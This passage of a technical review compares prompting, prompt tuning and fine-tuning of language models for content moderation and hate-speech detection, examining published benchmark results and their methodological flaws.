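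The procedure has a flaw, however. The software processed comments in batches of 100 and took the ten examples from the batch it was about to score, so a tenth of the comments appeared in the prompt with their answers. This inflates the result but probably doesn't explain most of it. Even if GPT-3.5 got all ten right, leaving them out would lower F1 only to about 0.82, by a rough calculation from the published averages and the dataset's 18% share of toxic comments.

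### Small gains and losses

Examples have not always helped. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) includes an early test on hate speech in English, Italian, Portuguese, Polish and Spanish, and concludes that the models of the time made poor use of examples.

Prome, Tamiti and Barua (2025), in *Leveraging the Potential of Prompt Engineering for Hate Speech Detection*, found that adding examples to the prompt gave almost no benefit with Llama 2 7B, which they had first fine-tuned on a small sample. They tested it on 500 texts each from Bengali, English, German and Hindi datasets. Its average F1 score across the four datasets was 35 without examples, 34 with four examples, 37 with eight and 40 with sixteen. On a balanced dataset, a program that always gave the same answer would score about 33 on this version of F1. Adding examples also raised an index combining computing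 time, electricity and carbon emissions from 0.61 to between 0.80 and 0.87.

The best way to prompt can also differ by language. *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?* (Ghorbanpour et al., 2025) tested several multilingual models in eight non-English languages and found that a language often needed its own prompting technique. A platform should therefore not assume that a prompt that works well in one language will work well in another.

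### Why the studies disagree

The table puts the main results together. The metrics differ, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Study | Model | Examples | Metric | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AfriHate* | Mistral 7B | 5 | Macro-F1 | 13.1 | 39.4 |
| Zubair and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 10, from the batch being scored | F1 | 67.0 | 85.7 |
| Bonagiri and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 12, retrieved | Accuracy | 69 | 78.6 |
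| Kim and Lee | Qwen2.5 7B | 8, random | Macro-F1 | 69.5 | 70.5 |
| Kim and Lee | Qwen2.5 7B | 8, retrieved by BM25 | Macro-F1 | 69.5 | 73.8 |
| Prome and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 16 | Weighted F1 | 35.0 | 39.5 |

The cause of a model's low initial score seems to matter more than how low the score is. The model with the lowest initial score had the most room to improve and gained the most in the table, but Llama 2 also started very low and barely improved. Examples can correct a misunderstanding about the form of the answer, which was probably Mistral's problem in *AfriHate*. Llama 2 often refused to classify the texts at all, and adding a few more offensive comments to the prompt would not obviously make it refuse less often.

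The choice of examples matters, because Kim and Lee changed only the examples and the gain grew from one point to more than seven. The choice of examples may also have hurt Llama 2's performance. One published example in its prompts labels a sentence calling a man a pervert as "not hate speech", while another prompt in the same paper treats a nearly identical sentence as hate speech. When Prome and colleagues instead showed the model texts that it had misclassified, with explanations, the average F1 rose to 61, a much larger improvement than they got by increasing the number of examples from four to sixteen.

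How much examples help probably also depends a good deal on the label scheme. Examples are most informative when the labels don't match what the model would ordinarily classify as harmful. The YouTube prompts asked only whether a video was "harmful", without saying that clickbait counted, so the examples had to show that it did. Five decided cases similarly helped Jev apply Facebook's 41 hate-speech rules in the test by Mazzoni and Failla. By contrast, when Zhang, Zhang and Mi had three models sort film reviews into positive and negative, all three scored above 0.9 however many examples they got, because they didn't need examples to interpret the labels.

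The effect of language is harder to separate from the other causes, because a dataset in another language usually also has different annotators and a different definition of hate. Prome and colleagues translated all the non-English texts into English before classifying them, and Llama 2 also did badly on the texts originally in English, so Bengali and Hindi can't be the main cause of their poor results.

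How much examples help must depend partly on model strength, since the early multilingual models and Llama 2 gained least. But *From BERT to Qwen* (2025) reports that examples substantially improved small Qwen and Gemma models on hate speech, so small size alone doesn't prevent gains. A model has to answer rather than refuse, and it has to follow the pattern in the examples. Many models with 7 billion parameters can now do both.

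All the models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, including the GPT-3.5 in the study from November 2026. Stronger models may have less need of examples to learn the answer format and the general notion of harm, but Jev's gain from decided cases suggests they would still need them to learn a community's unwritten customs.

### Hundreds of examples

Newer models accept much longer prompts, so including enough examples might replace training. Zhang, Zhang and Mi compared Llama 3.1 8B with a BERT encoder that they fine-tuned on each dataset's full training set. On toxic comments, Llama had an F1 of 0.971 with 128 random examples in its prompt, while BERT had 0.969 after training on 4,000. On spam, Llama had an F1 of 0.994 with 128 balanced, retrieved examples, while BERT had 0.985.

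This is good evidence that a prompt can match an older encoder on easy data. The toxicity result used about 3% as many labels as BERT, since the examples were random and no larger pool was needed. But the difference of 0.002 is negligible on a test set of 1,000 comments, and the prompted scores are slightly inflated because they are the best of many settings tried on the test data.

The gap between prompting and fine-tuning is wider on harder material. On the indirect hate speech studied by Kim and Lee, the adaptive method of choosing examples reached 77.5% accuracy with Qwen2.5 7B, while a fine-tuned Flan-T5 large, a much smaller generative model, reached 81.5%. Choosing better examples had narrowed the gap but not closed it. Ghorbanpour and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuned encoders beat prompting on most of their datasets of real posts.

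With only a few labels, the comparison can go either way. In *AfriHate*, SetFit, a method that trains a small sentence encoder on very few examples, averaged 46.2 with ten examples, against 40.5 for Mistral 7B with ten in its prompt. On the YouTube titles, GPT-4o mini with twelve examples scored 11 points above the best small network trained to learn from twelve. The prompted model did better where it could already handle the language well. GPT-4o mini also received a new selection of examples for each title, which required more than twelve labels in total.

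With long prompts, Llama classified ordinary posts less well than benchmark texts. Zhang, Zhang and Mi labelled 3,000 posts from Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, and tested Llama on them with 48 examples from the public datasets in its prompt. F1 was 0.795, compared with 0.887 on the benchmarks. Replacing these examples with labelled Mastodon posts unexpectedly lowered F1 to 0.770. The researchers suspect that the posts were too messy for the model to work out from the labels alone why each one was harmful or benign.

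Adding a written reason to each Mastodon example raised F1 to 0.875. The share of benign posts that the model wrongly flagged fell from 22% to 2%, while recall fell from 0.84 to 0.80. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the reasons after being given the correct labels, so adding them required little human work. The reasons in the examples may not have caused the whole improvement, because the new format also had Llama write its own reason before choosing a label, which may have helped by itself. The Mastodon test didn't include a fine-tuned classifier, so it doesn't show whether 0.875 is close to what training would achieve.

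### Prompt tuning

Prompt tuning replaces written examples with vectors that a training program learns. A language model turns every token of its input into a vector before doing anything else. Prompt tuning adds m extra vectors, v₁ to v_m, which need not correspond to any word. The program then uses labelled comments to find the values that make the correct labels most probable:

minimise −Σ log P(yᵢ | v₁, …, v_m, xᵢ) by changing only v₁, …, v_m

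The model's weights stay fixed. Twenty vectors of 768 numbers each, the size that BERT uses, contain 15,360 trainable numbers, while the model has more than 100 million. The prompt also stays short however many labelled comments are used for training. But moderators can't read the vectors as they could read examples, and the platform needs enough access to the model to train the vectors.

Zubair and colleagues used a multilingual BERT to detect toxic comments in Roman Urdu. BERT can predict a missing word, so they added a short sentence with a blank to each comment, roughly "This is ___". They classified a comment as toxic if BERT predicted a word such as *nafrat* (hatred) and as non-toxic if it predicted one such as *pyaar* (love). One version used a fixed sentence, and another, called mixed prompting, included trainable vectors in the sentence.

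The mixed version's F1 score rose from 0.601 with 32 training comments to 0.653 with 64 and 0.685 with 128. The results tables do not support the 0.87 given in the paper's abstract. The best fixed sentence reached 0.681 with 128 comments, so the learned vectors made almost no difference. GPT-3.5 did much better with ten written examples, even after allowing for the flaw in that test.

In an earlier study, the same group fine-tuned the same BERT model with LoRA and reached 0.82. The two set-ups differ, so the gap of more than 13 points doesn't reliably measure LoRA's advantage. Still, given this result, a platform that can already train its own model has little reason to train only a few vectors in the prompt.

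## Fine-tuning on labelled text

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights using labelled comments, so the prompt doesn't need to include those examples. The neighbourhood forum can use thousands of past decisions while sending the model only the new comment. But the forum has to run the training, and the model also learns any mistakes and quirks in the labels.

### One training step

Training repeats a short procedure many times. Suppose the forum's moderators removed the bicycle comment, so its label y is 1 (a permitted comment would have a label of 0). The encoder processes the comment and gives a probability p of 0.30 that it is a violation. The training program then computes the cross-entropy loss:

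L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Since y is 1, only the first term counts, and the loss is −ln 0.30 = 1.20. If the encoder had given a probability of 0.95, the loss would have been 0.05. The loss grows without limit as the probability of the correct label approaches zero, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than one made with less confidence.

Next, the program works backwards through the encoder and calculates how a small change in each weight w would affect the loss. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

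w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For a weight in the output layer, the derivative ∂L/∂w is (p − y) × h, where h is the number that the weight multiplies. If p − y is −0.70 and h is 0.5, the derivative is −0.70 × 0.5 = −0.35. With a learning rate of 0.00002, the weight rises by 0.000007. One such change has almost no effect, but the program adjusts millions of weights at once and repeats the step thousands of times.

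The program usually averages the loss over a small batch of comments before each update, and many programs also adapt the step size for each weight. *NLPeace@GermEval Shared Task 2025* (Göttfert, Huber and Mariani, 2025) describes training a German BERT to find calls to action in tweets, using batches of eight. At that batch size, three passes through 6,840 tweets come to 2,565 updates.

### A class score or a written answer

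The encoder's output layer, called a classification head, is small. BERT's vector has 768 numbers, so a head that produces one score needs only 769 weights, including a constant. These weights start out random, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the encoder.

When a generative model is trained to write the label instead, the loss is −ln P(correct answer | prompt). If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 when "yes" is correct, the loss is again 1.20. But this model divides its probability among all the tokens it could write, so training also has to teach it to answer only "yes" or "no".

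*From Specialization to Generalization* describes HIPPO, a single model that can detect hateful text, sort it into categories, mark the toxic words or rewrite it politely. Its developers computed the loss only on the answers, so training did not push the model to reproduce the abusive texts. For questions with several categories, they had the model answer with a letter, which worked much better than writing out the category's name.

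A classification head always gives a usable score, whereas a generative model can write something that isn't one of the labels. But the generative model has already learned something about what "hateful" means before fine-tuning, and its prompt can include the policy. A new head's outputs have no connection to the labels until it is trained.

### LoRA

Changing every weight in a large generative model takes a lot of memory. LoRA needs less because it trains only a correction to each large weight matrix W, built from two thin matrices, A and B:

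W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. If the rank r is 16, A is 16 × 4,096 and B is 4,096 × 16. Together they have 131,072 weights, or 0.8% of the number in the original matrix. The constant α sets the strength of the correction.

When a vector of 4,096 numbers enters this part of the model, A reduces it to 16 numbers, and B expands these back to 4,096. The correction can therefore depend on only 16 combinations of the input's features, though a yes-or-no decision may not need more. B usually starts as all zeros, so the model behaves as before until training begins.

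LoRA mainly reduces the memory needed for training. A common type of training program stores three extra numbers for every weight it changes, and with LoRA it changes less than 1% of the weights. QLoRA reduces memory use further by compressing the original weights. The four billion weights of HIPPO's base model take up about 8 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but about 2 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Training HIPPO took about a day on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor, and training a version with 32 billion weights took about four days.

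LoRA's small matrices, known as an adapter, can also be stored separately from the model, so a platform can keep one model in memory and switch adapters for different kinds of violation. Vibhor Kumar (2024), in *AI Frontiers in Trust and Safety*, describes a system at the dating app Tinder in which adapters for particular tasks share one model.

### Rare violations, memorised comments and leaked answers

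Most of what people post breaks no rules, so violations can be a very small share of a training set. According to Google Research's *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, fewer than 1% of ads in ordinary traffic are clickbait. If exactly 1% of the forum's comments were violations, a model that learned only that rate, and gave every comment a 0.01 probability of being a violation, would have an average loss of only 0.056 even though it couldn't recognise one.

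One remedy is to train on equal numbers of violations and permitted comments, and another is to multiply the loss on each violation. *Hate Speech Classification in Roman Urdu* (Zubair, 2025) weighted each class by the inverse of its frequency. If a tenth of the comments were toxic, each toxic comment would count nine times as much as a non-toxic one. Both methods make the model behave as if violations were common, so the forum would have to choose its threshold again using ordinary traffic.

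Fine-tuning can also cause overfitting. A model with billions of weights can memorise a few thousand comments, and its loss on those comments keeps falling after it has stopped improving on new ones. It can also learn a shortcut, so that if every training comment about bicycles happened to be an insinuation about the new families, it might start flagging posts that offer a bicycle for sale. Engineers watch for overfitting by measuring the loss on validation comments after each pass through the training data, and stop training when that loss begins to rise.

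Near-identical comments make overfitting worse because the model trains on the same text repeatedly. *Adapting Large Language Models for Content Moderation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) grouped similar Chinese texts within each category and kept one from each group. Exact copies can also be a problem if they have different labels. HIPPO's developers removed 25,147 duplicates, about 4% of their data.

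Validation only works if the model has not seen the validation comments during training. Göttfert and colleagues discovered after the competition's deadline that their trial set was part of their training set. Their German BERT had scored 0.98 on the trial set for tweets that approve of violence, but scored 0.76 on the hidden test set. A platform whose users repost the same messages can make the same mistake by splitting its data at random.

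### Training on written reasons

A label records the decision but not the reason for it. In 2023, Ma and colleagues at Tencent added reasons to the training data so that the model would learn to write an analysis before its verdict. They trained two open models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using 1,200 texts in each of six categories, including gambling, violence and harmless text.

Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write the reasons without showing it the correct labels, because they feared that it would invent a justification for any answer they gave it. They then compared its verdicts with the human labels. In one version of the experiment they discarded the texts that GPT-4 had got wrong, and in another they first let it try again.

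| Training data for the 7-billion model | Average F1 on the six categories |
|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 45.3 |
| GPT-4's reasons and verdicts, unchecked | 71.5 |
| The same, without the texts GPT-4 got wrong | 76.3 |
| The same, after one retry for each wrong text | 76.8 |
| GPT-4 itself, prompt only | 72.3 |

The small model nearly matched GPT-4 after learning from it alone, and the human labels improved it further. With the last method, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 13 points higher than GPT-4 on political content, which came from the company's own business data. The two models scored the same on pornography. This suggests that training helped mainly where the company set its own rules about what to allow.

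Training on the reasons helped even when the model later left them out of its answers. When Ma and colleagues had the trained 7-billion-parameter model give only its verdict, it still scored 74.4, and the larger model lost no accuracy. A platform could therefore obtain the reasons once, for training, and then moderate comments without generating an analysis of each one.

Ma and colleagues also argue that training on labels alone causes severe overfitting. Their 13-billion-parameter label-only model put every text from an outside dataset into the same category. But their main results on the six Chinese categories do not include a label-only model, so it is unclear how much the reasons helped on the original task. Later projects also trained models on labels alone and saw no similar collapse.

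### Fifteen Reddit communities

*SLM-Mod* (Zhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) tested how well training can capture a community's own standards. Its dataset contains 10,000 comments from each of 15 large Reddit communities. Moderators had removed half of these comments. For each community, the study used 8,000 comments for training and 2,000 for testing.

They trained three open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral NeMo), making a separate version for every community. They used rank-16 LoRA and a single pass through the data. They compared these versions with three larger models that they only prompted: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Command R+, which has 104 billion parameters. All the models received the comment, the comment before it and the community's rules, and had to answer "True" or "False".

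On average, the trained models were 11.5 percentage points more accurate than the prompted ones. Much of this came from recall, as a comparison of Mistral NeMo with GPT-4o shows:

| Community | Accuracy, trained Mistral | Accuracy, prompted GPT-4o | Recall, trained Mistral | Recall, prompted GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/askscience | 74.5 | 54.1 | 76.0 | 13.0 |
| r/AskHistorians | 76.9 | 59.2 | 76.9 | 25.2 |
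| r/changemyview | 91.6 | 76.6 | 93.5 | 70.1 |
| r/politics | 79.3 | 74.2 | 74.0 | 67.1 |
| r/movies | 83.2 | 79.8 | 78.1 | 66.1 |
| r/AskReddit | 64.9 | 60.2 | 58.5 | 42.3 |
| Average of all 15 | 77.9 | 65.8 | 77.7 | 44.7 |

Without fine-tuning, Mistral NeMo averaged about 61% accuracy with the same kind of prompt. Fine-tuning therefore added nearly 17 percentage points to the same model, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result.

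Zhan and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the prompted models are more precise. This is true mainly of Command R+, which had an average precision of 85.5% but caught fewer than a quarter of the removed comments. GPT-4o's precision was 76.3%, slightly below trained Mistral's 77.6%. The trained model might have matched Command R+'s precision at a stricter threshold, but the main comparison didn't test this because it used only the models' True or False answers.

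Putting labelled examples in the prompt did little for GPT-4o. In the five communities where prompting already worked best, adding two or four random examples changed its accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.6 points. GPT-4o mini got worse in every case, by up to 12 points, while Command R+ improved by 2 to 7 points but remained less accurate than the trained models. Zhan and colleagues didn't test examples in r/askscience, where the prompted models had the most room to improve, or choose examples for their similarity to the comment being classified.

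The trained models' apparent mistakes in r/changemyview give some idea of what they learned. When someone changes a member's mind there, the member awards them a symbol called a delta, and a rule forbids misusing it. The models flagged short comments that moderators had left up, such as a bare delta, which an outsider would hardly guess could break a rule. Zhan and colleagues concluded that the models were probably right, because the training data contained nearly identical comments that moderators had removed.

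However, the small trained models were more likely than GPT-4o to flag harmless short comments, including one that said only "Very succinctly stated". They also missed removed comments about war, political controversies and gender that all the larger models caught. Training made the small models better at applying the community's customs, but they still lacked some of the larger models' general judgement.

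### Was the Reddit comparison fair?

Measuring accuracy on a balanced test set favours the trained models. Moderators had removed half the test comments, so missing removals greatly lowers a cautious model's accuracy. Based on the published averages, GPT-4o wrongly flagged roughly 14% of the comments that moderators had left up, and trained Mistral roughly 22%. If only 5% of comments were removals, the same error rates would give GPT-4o an accuracy of about 84% and Mistral about 78%, reversing their order.

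That reversal is due more to how accuracy is measured than to the models. GPT-4o would still miss more than half the violations, and in the two communities where Zhan and colleagues tested a lower share of removed comments, the trained model still ranked comments better across all thresholds. The balanced test exaggerates the trained model's advantage in everyday accuracy, but that model does separate violating comments from the rest better than GPT-4o.

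A more awkward problem is that the community rules may not be the ones in force when the posts were removed. The removals date from May 2016 to February 2017, but Zhan and colleagues downloaded the rules from Reddit for a paper published in 2024. A prompted model depends on those rules, whereas a trained model can still learn what moderators removed from 8,000 decisions made at the time. The mismatch probably made prompting look worse, though nobody has measured by how much.

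The version of the prompted model mattered too. GPT-4o's May 2024 release caught 55.7% of removed comments, but the August release caught only 44.7%. The trained model's lead in recall was therefore 22 points over the May release and 33 over the August release, with no change to the trained model itself. If a platform prompts a commercial model, an update can shift its moderation standard in the same way.

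Training added 20 points in r/askscience but only 3 in r/movies. These flaws, outdated rules and a balanced test, can't easily explain that difference. A simpler explanation is that r/askscience enforces unusual standards, while r/movies removes many comments that most people would find rude.

### HIPPO and 36 datasets

HIPPO is a single model that learned from many communities and definitions at once, whereas Zhan and colleagues trained a separate model for each community. Its training data combines about 650,000 English examples from 36 datasets, covering Twitter, Reddit, news comments and remarks on computer code. The examples keep their original labels instead of being reduced to "hate" and "not hate". HIPPO is based on Qwen3 4B, fine-tuned on the whole collection with QLoRA.

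HIPPO averaged 70.3 across 17 tasks from nine datasets, compared with 50.4 for the same Qwen model with a prompt and 55.3 for GPT-5 mini. Two of the tasks involve marking toxic words or rewriting a sentence. On the other 15, which are classification tasks, HIPPO averaged 71.0, prompted Qwen 52.4 and GPT-5 mini 58.6, so HIPPO's lead over GPT-5 mini shrinks from 15 points to about 12.

The average hides very large differences:

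| Task | Prompted Qwen3 4B | Prompted GPT-5 mini | HIPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval20 A: is a tweet offensive? | 80.8 | 89.7 | 92.8 |
| HateXplain: hateful, offensive or normal? | 46.8 | 40.8 | 69.5 |
| HatEval19 B: is hate aimed at an individual, and is it aggressive? | 33.3 | 35.0 | 80.0 |
| HatEval19 A: does a tweet express hate towards immigrants or women? | 58.1 | 66.8 | 56.8 |
| HASOC19 C: is the abuse targeted? | 63.4 | 58.0 | 52.8 |
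| OffensEval20 B: is the offence targeted? | 72.8 | 67.1 | 66.2 |

Prompting did better than fine-tuning on the last three tasks, both with GPT-5 mini and with the Qwen model without fine-tuning. Two of these tasks concern whether abuse has a target. In their training data, 85% and 88% of the examples were targeted, so HIPPO may have learned to answer "targeted" too readily. On data where 85% of the examples are targeted, always answering "targeted" would give a macro-F1 of about 46, not far below HIPPO's 52.8 on HASOC19.

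HatEval19 B's annotators counted a tweet as targeted only if it was aimed at an individual, whereas other datasets also count attacks on groups. The prompts for HIPPO and its rivals didn't include the annotators' guidelines. HIPPO could learn the narrower meaning from thousands of labels, but the prompted models had no information about it. Adding a one-sentence definition to their prompts might have closed a good part of the 45-point gap.

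HIPPO's developers acknowledge this weakness. They wrote their prompts by hand without optimising them, and left out definitions and guidelines because many of the datasets don't provide them. They argue that finding the best prompt for each task would probably take longer than training the model. That may be true for 17 research tasks, but a platform with one written policy has time to work on its prompt for a few days. They also tried adding labelled examples, but couldn't find a version that did as well as the plain prompt.

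The comparison therefore shows that training beats a prompt that asks a short question without giving a policy, but training might not beat a prompt with full guidelines by 20 points, or even by 10. GPT-5 mini is also a small model, and stronger ones were available by the time HIPPO came out.

Training failed with Qwen3 0.6B, which averaged 29.4 and often did worse than guessing. According to HIPPO's developers, the model frequently didn't answer "yes" or "no" when the question required it, and their software didn't force it to. Restricting its output to the permitted labels would probably have raised the score somewhat, and a classification head would have avoided the problem.

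The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 71.7, only 1.4 points more than HIPPO, although it gained 6 points on the fine-grained types of sexism. The best published systems for the same tasks, many of them encoders built for a single dataset, averaged 68.5. HIPPO had a higher average but beat them on only seven of the 17 tasks, so a platform with only one task has no strong reason to prefer a generative model to a well-trained encoder.

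### Two smaller comparisons

The organisers of GermEval 2025, a research competition on harmful German text, supplied about 11,500 tweets from the network of an extremist group, which trained coders had labelled. Göttfert and colleagues entered both an ordinary encoder, their German BERT, and Mixtral, an open generative model that they prompted with four labelled examples.

| Task | Fine-tuned German BERT | Mixtral with four examples |
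|---|---|---|
| Calls to action | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Approval of violence | 0.76 | 0.71 |

BERT's 24-point macro-F1 lead over Mixtral on calls to action is not clear evidence for training, because Mixtral's prompt contained the wrong question. It told Mixtral to answer "TRUE" if the tweet contained hate speech. A tweet urging everyone to bring ten people to a demonstration is a call to action but isn't hateful, so a model that followed the prompt correctly would misclassify it. This didn't affect BERT, which learned the task from the labels.

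The prompt about violence did describe the task, and there the gap was only 5 points. A better prompt might have narrowed or even closed it. The organisers had written a prompt with a definition of violence and six examples, which raised the score of another open model, Qwen2.5 32B, from 0.69 to 0.76 on the trial set. Göttfert and colleagues left that prompt out of their final entry because they wanted to test their own. The trial and test sets differ, so this doesn't prove that prompting would have matched BERT.

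*From BERT to Qwen* (Mon Gomis, Fenollosa Arguedas and Lecumberri Arteta, 2025) compares three small fine-tuned models on one English hate-speech dataset. Two are encoders, DistilBERT and a version of RoBERTa already trained on tweets, and the third is the generative model Qwen1.5 0.5B. Qwen scored slightly higher than the encoders, which also had F1 scores above 0.80 on both classes. All three did better than Gemma 3 1B, which was prompted but not fine-tuned, even when its prompt included eight examples.

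Qwen1.5's success at this size suggests that size alone doesn't explain why HIPPO's smallest version failed. That version had to learn 61 kinds of question and answer, while Qwen1.5 had to learn one. But Qwen1.5's narrow lead over the encoders is weak evidence that generative models are better. It was trained for three passes through the data, compared with two for the encoders. Mon Gomis and colleagues also balanced the classes by duplicating some texts before splitting the data into training and validation sets, so copies of the same text may have ended up in both.

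### A marketplace for home repairs

Companies rarely publish comparisons of this kind, but Thumbtack, an American marketplace for hiring plumbers, cleaners and other professionals, has done so. It screens messages between customers and professionals for abuse, and also for job requests and proposals of business partnerships, which break its rules but aren't harmful in any general sense.

ZenML's *Fine-tuned LLM for Message Content Moderation and Trust & Safety* (2024), an entry in a collection of industry cases, gives the most detailed account. Thumbtack first tried several prompts with two popular language models on 1,000 messages, a tenth of them suspicious. The best prompt had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. The company then fine-tuned a model on tens of thousands of labelled messages, and it reached an AUROC of 0.93.

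Two Thumbtack employees, Raghavan and Demsyn-Jones, confirm the outline of this story in *Thumbtack Powering Safe, Smart Home Services on Databricks with GenAI*, published on the website of Databricks, a software supplier. They report that fine-tuning on Thumbtack's own labels raised precision by a factor of 3.7 and recall by a factor of 1.5. They don't mention the figures of 0.56 and 0.93, which come second-hand from ZenML.

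The improvements in precision and recall are relative to Thumbtack's previous system, which included an older kind of neural network, not to a prompted model. The old system was also poor. Neither measure can exceed 100%, so improvements this large mean that its precision was at most 27% and its recall at most 67%.

An AUROC of 0.56 is surprisingly low for prompts that, according to ZenML, listed specific criteria, since language models can usually recognise plain abuse or a request for work. Perhaps the prompts were poor, or the labels depended on distinctions that the criteria didn't mention. We can't tell, because ZenML doesn't identify the models or the prompts. The case is good evidence that fine-tuning worked for Thumbtack, but it only weakly suggests that a careful prompt couldn't have worked too.

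### Recognising harm or learning one dataset's line

Fine-tuning can improve a classifier in two ways. The model may become better at recognising harm in general, for example by learning that a remark about counting bicycles can be an accusation of theft. Or it may learn what a particular group of annotators or moderators counts as harmful. A higher score on the same dataset could come from either, but the pattern of gains offers some clues about which.

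Roughly 70% of HIPPO's gain over the prompted model depended on having labels from the dataset being tested. The prompted model averaged 50.4. Training on only the other datasets' labels raised the average by 6 points to 56.4, and including the tested dataset's own labels added another 14. Models trained on each dataset alone averaged 68.0, almost as much as HIPPO trained on all 36.

The 6 points come only partly from a better sense of harm, because training on other datasets also teaches the model how to answer the questions. The 14 points include skills that the other datasets didn't teach, such as sorting sexism into a particular set of types. The split between 6 and 14 is an average, and training on other datasets helped more with broad yes-or-no questions than with fine distinctions.

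Results on individual tasks fit this pattern. GPT-5 mini came within about 3 points of HIPPO at judging whether a tweet was offensive, a question most people would understand without instructions. It fell 29 points behind on HateXplain, where the model has to separate "hateful" from "merely offensive" as the dataset's annotators did. On Reddit, training also helped least in communities whose standards seem close to ordinary politeness.

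For a strong model, most of the measured gain on a dataset probably comes from learning that dataset's boundary between harmful and acceptable text. Small models gain more in general moderation ability, since some could barely do the task beforehand. Before training, two of the three models that Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned performed close to chance, and one of these flagged almost nothing.

Even when a platform sets its own standard for what to allow, as Thumbtack did for job seekers, it could put some of that standard in a prompt instead of training on it. The forum could collect the comments that its trained model gets right and its prompted model gets wrong, and ask a moderator to explain each decision. If the moderator can state a rule in one sentence, such as the exception for jokes in match threads, the forum can add it to the policy and test the prompt again. Training helps more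 when the moderators agree on the decisions but can't explain them, or when the explanations would make the policy extremely long.

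## How many labels are needed, and how good they must be

A platform whose standards are too intricate to write down needs to know how many comments its moderators must label before fine-tuning works better than prompting. Published estimates range from about 100 to tens of thousands. They come from different tasks and from comparisons with different prompted models, and they all depend on the quality of the labels.

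### Learning curves and crossover points

A learning curve plots a model's score against the number of labels in its training set. Engineers draw one by training the same model on samples of different sizes, such as 100, 250 and 500 comments, and testing each version on the same held-out comments. The curve usually rises steeply and then flattens, because the first examples cover the common cases and later ones mostly repeat them.

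A prompted model uses no training labels, so its score is a horizontal line on the same chart. The crossover point is where the curve rises above that line. Chance makes this point hard to locate, since another training sample or another test set would give slightly different scores. Iqbal and colleagues allowed for both. For each label budget b they trained K versions of a model on different random samples and averaged the difference from the decision model Jev:

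Δ(b) = (1/K) × Σ F(version k, trained on b labels) − F(Jev)

Here F is macro-F1. Their software then resampled the versions and test examples 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the difference each time. The middle 95% of these differences form an interval, and the crossover is the smallest budget whose whole interval lies above zero.

On the hate-speech dataset HateXplain, a DeBERTa encoder trained on 100 labels beat Jev by 2.3 points, but the interval ran from −1.0 to 5.8, so the lead could have been due to chance. With 250 labels, the lead was 8.9 points, with an interval of 6.3 to 11.4. The encoder therefore needed between 100 and 250 labels to clearly beat Jev.

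### Jev against trained models

The experiment, from October 2026, gave Jev a question, the name of each possible label and a one-sentence description of each. Its trained rivals were DeBERTa-v3-large, Qwen3.5 4B fine-tuned with QLoRA, and a much simpler classifier that only weighs the words and word pairs in a text. HateXplain was the only moderation task, and Jev scored 51.4 on its three classes. Adding the published differences to that score gives these curves:

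| Training labels | Word-based classifier | DeBERTa | Qwen3.5 4B with QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45.9 | 53.7 | 58.4 |
| 250 | 49.8 | 60.3 | not tested |
| 500 | 52.5 | 62.5 | 63.7 |
| 1,000 | 56.0 | 64.9 | not tested |
| 2,500 | 60.3 | 67.8 | 66.7 |
| 5,000 | 62.4 | 69.1 | not tested |
| 15,330 (all) | 64.5 | 70.3 | not tested |

Between 250 and 2,500 labels, DeBERTa gained a little over two points each time the number of labels doubled. The last 10,000 labels added 1.2 points. The word-based classifier has no general knowledge of language, but it clearly overtook Jev between 500 and 1,000 labels.

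Jev was still the best of the untrained systems on HateXplain, ahead of two other decision models and two Qwen models that scored between 44.1 and 48.7. The experiment did not include the largest commercial language models. Like GPT-5 mini in the HIPPO comparison, Jev was not told where the annotators drew the line between hateful and offensive, because it did not receive their guidelines.

The other four datasets show how much the crossover depends on the task:

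| Dataset | Task | Classes | Jev | DeBERTa, all labels | Labels for DeBERTa to overtake Jev | Labels for Qwen to overtake Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Hate and offence | 3 | 51.4 | 70.3 | 100 to 250 | 100 or fewer |
| FPB | Tone of financial news | 3 | 75.2 | 87.0 | 250 to 500 | 100 or fewer |
| TREC-6 | Type of question | 6 | 92.2 | 97.1 | 1,000 to 2,500 | 500 to 2,500 |
| HWU64 | Requests to a home assistant | 64 | 90.8 | 93.9 | 2,500 to 5,000 | 500 to 2,500 |
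| CLINC150 | Requests to a digital assistant | 150 | 97.8 | 98.0 | Never clearly | 500 to 2,500, barely |

The two assistant datasets were easier than they look because each system chose among about 20 options that always included the right one. The results therefore leave out the mistakes a system could make in narrowing 150 options to 20.

Fine-tuned Qwen needed fewer labels because it could already do much of the task. Its prompt listed the options with their descriptions, so it could choose a category even without training examples for it. On CLINC150, a sample of 100 labels included no examples of 50 of the 150 categories. DeBERTa trained on that sample scored 76 points below Jev, while Qwen scored less than 3 points below. On HateXplain, Qwen's advantage disappeared as the number of labels grew, and with 2,500 labels DeBERTa was about a point ahead.

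### Labels for choosing the settings

These budgets don't include the labels used for validation. At every budget, Iqbal and colleagues used a separate validation set to choose DeBERTa's learning rate and which saved version of each model to keep. For HateXplain this set contained 1,921 posts, so the DeBERTa trained on 100 labels depended on 2,021 in total.

A rerun of the experiment counted the labels used to choose settings as part of the label budget. These made up a fifth of the total, so a model with 100 labels trained on 80 and used 20 to compare versions. DeBERTa's crossover stayed in the same range as before on each of the five datasets, including 100 to 250 labels on HateXplain. Qwen still overtook Jev on HateXplain with 100 labels or fewer, but only matched it on CLINC150.

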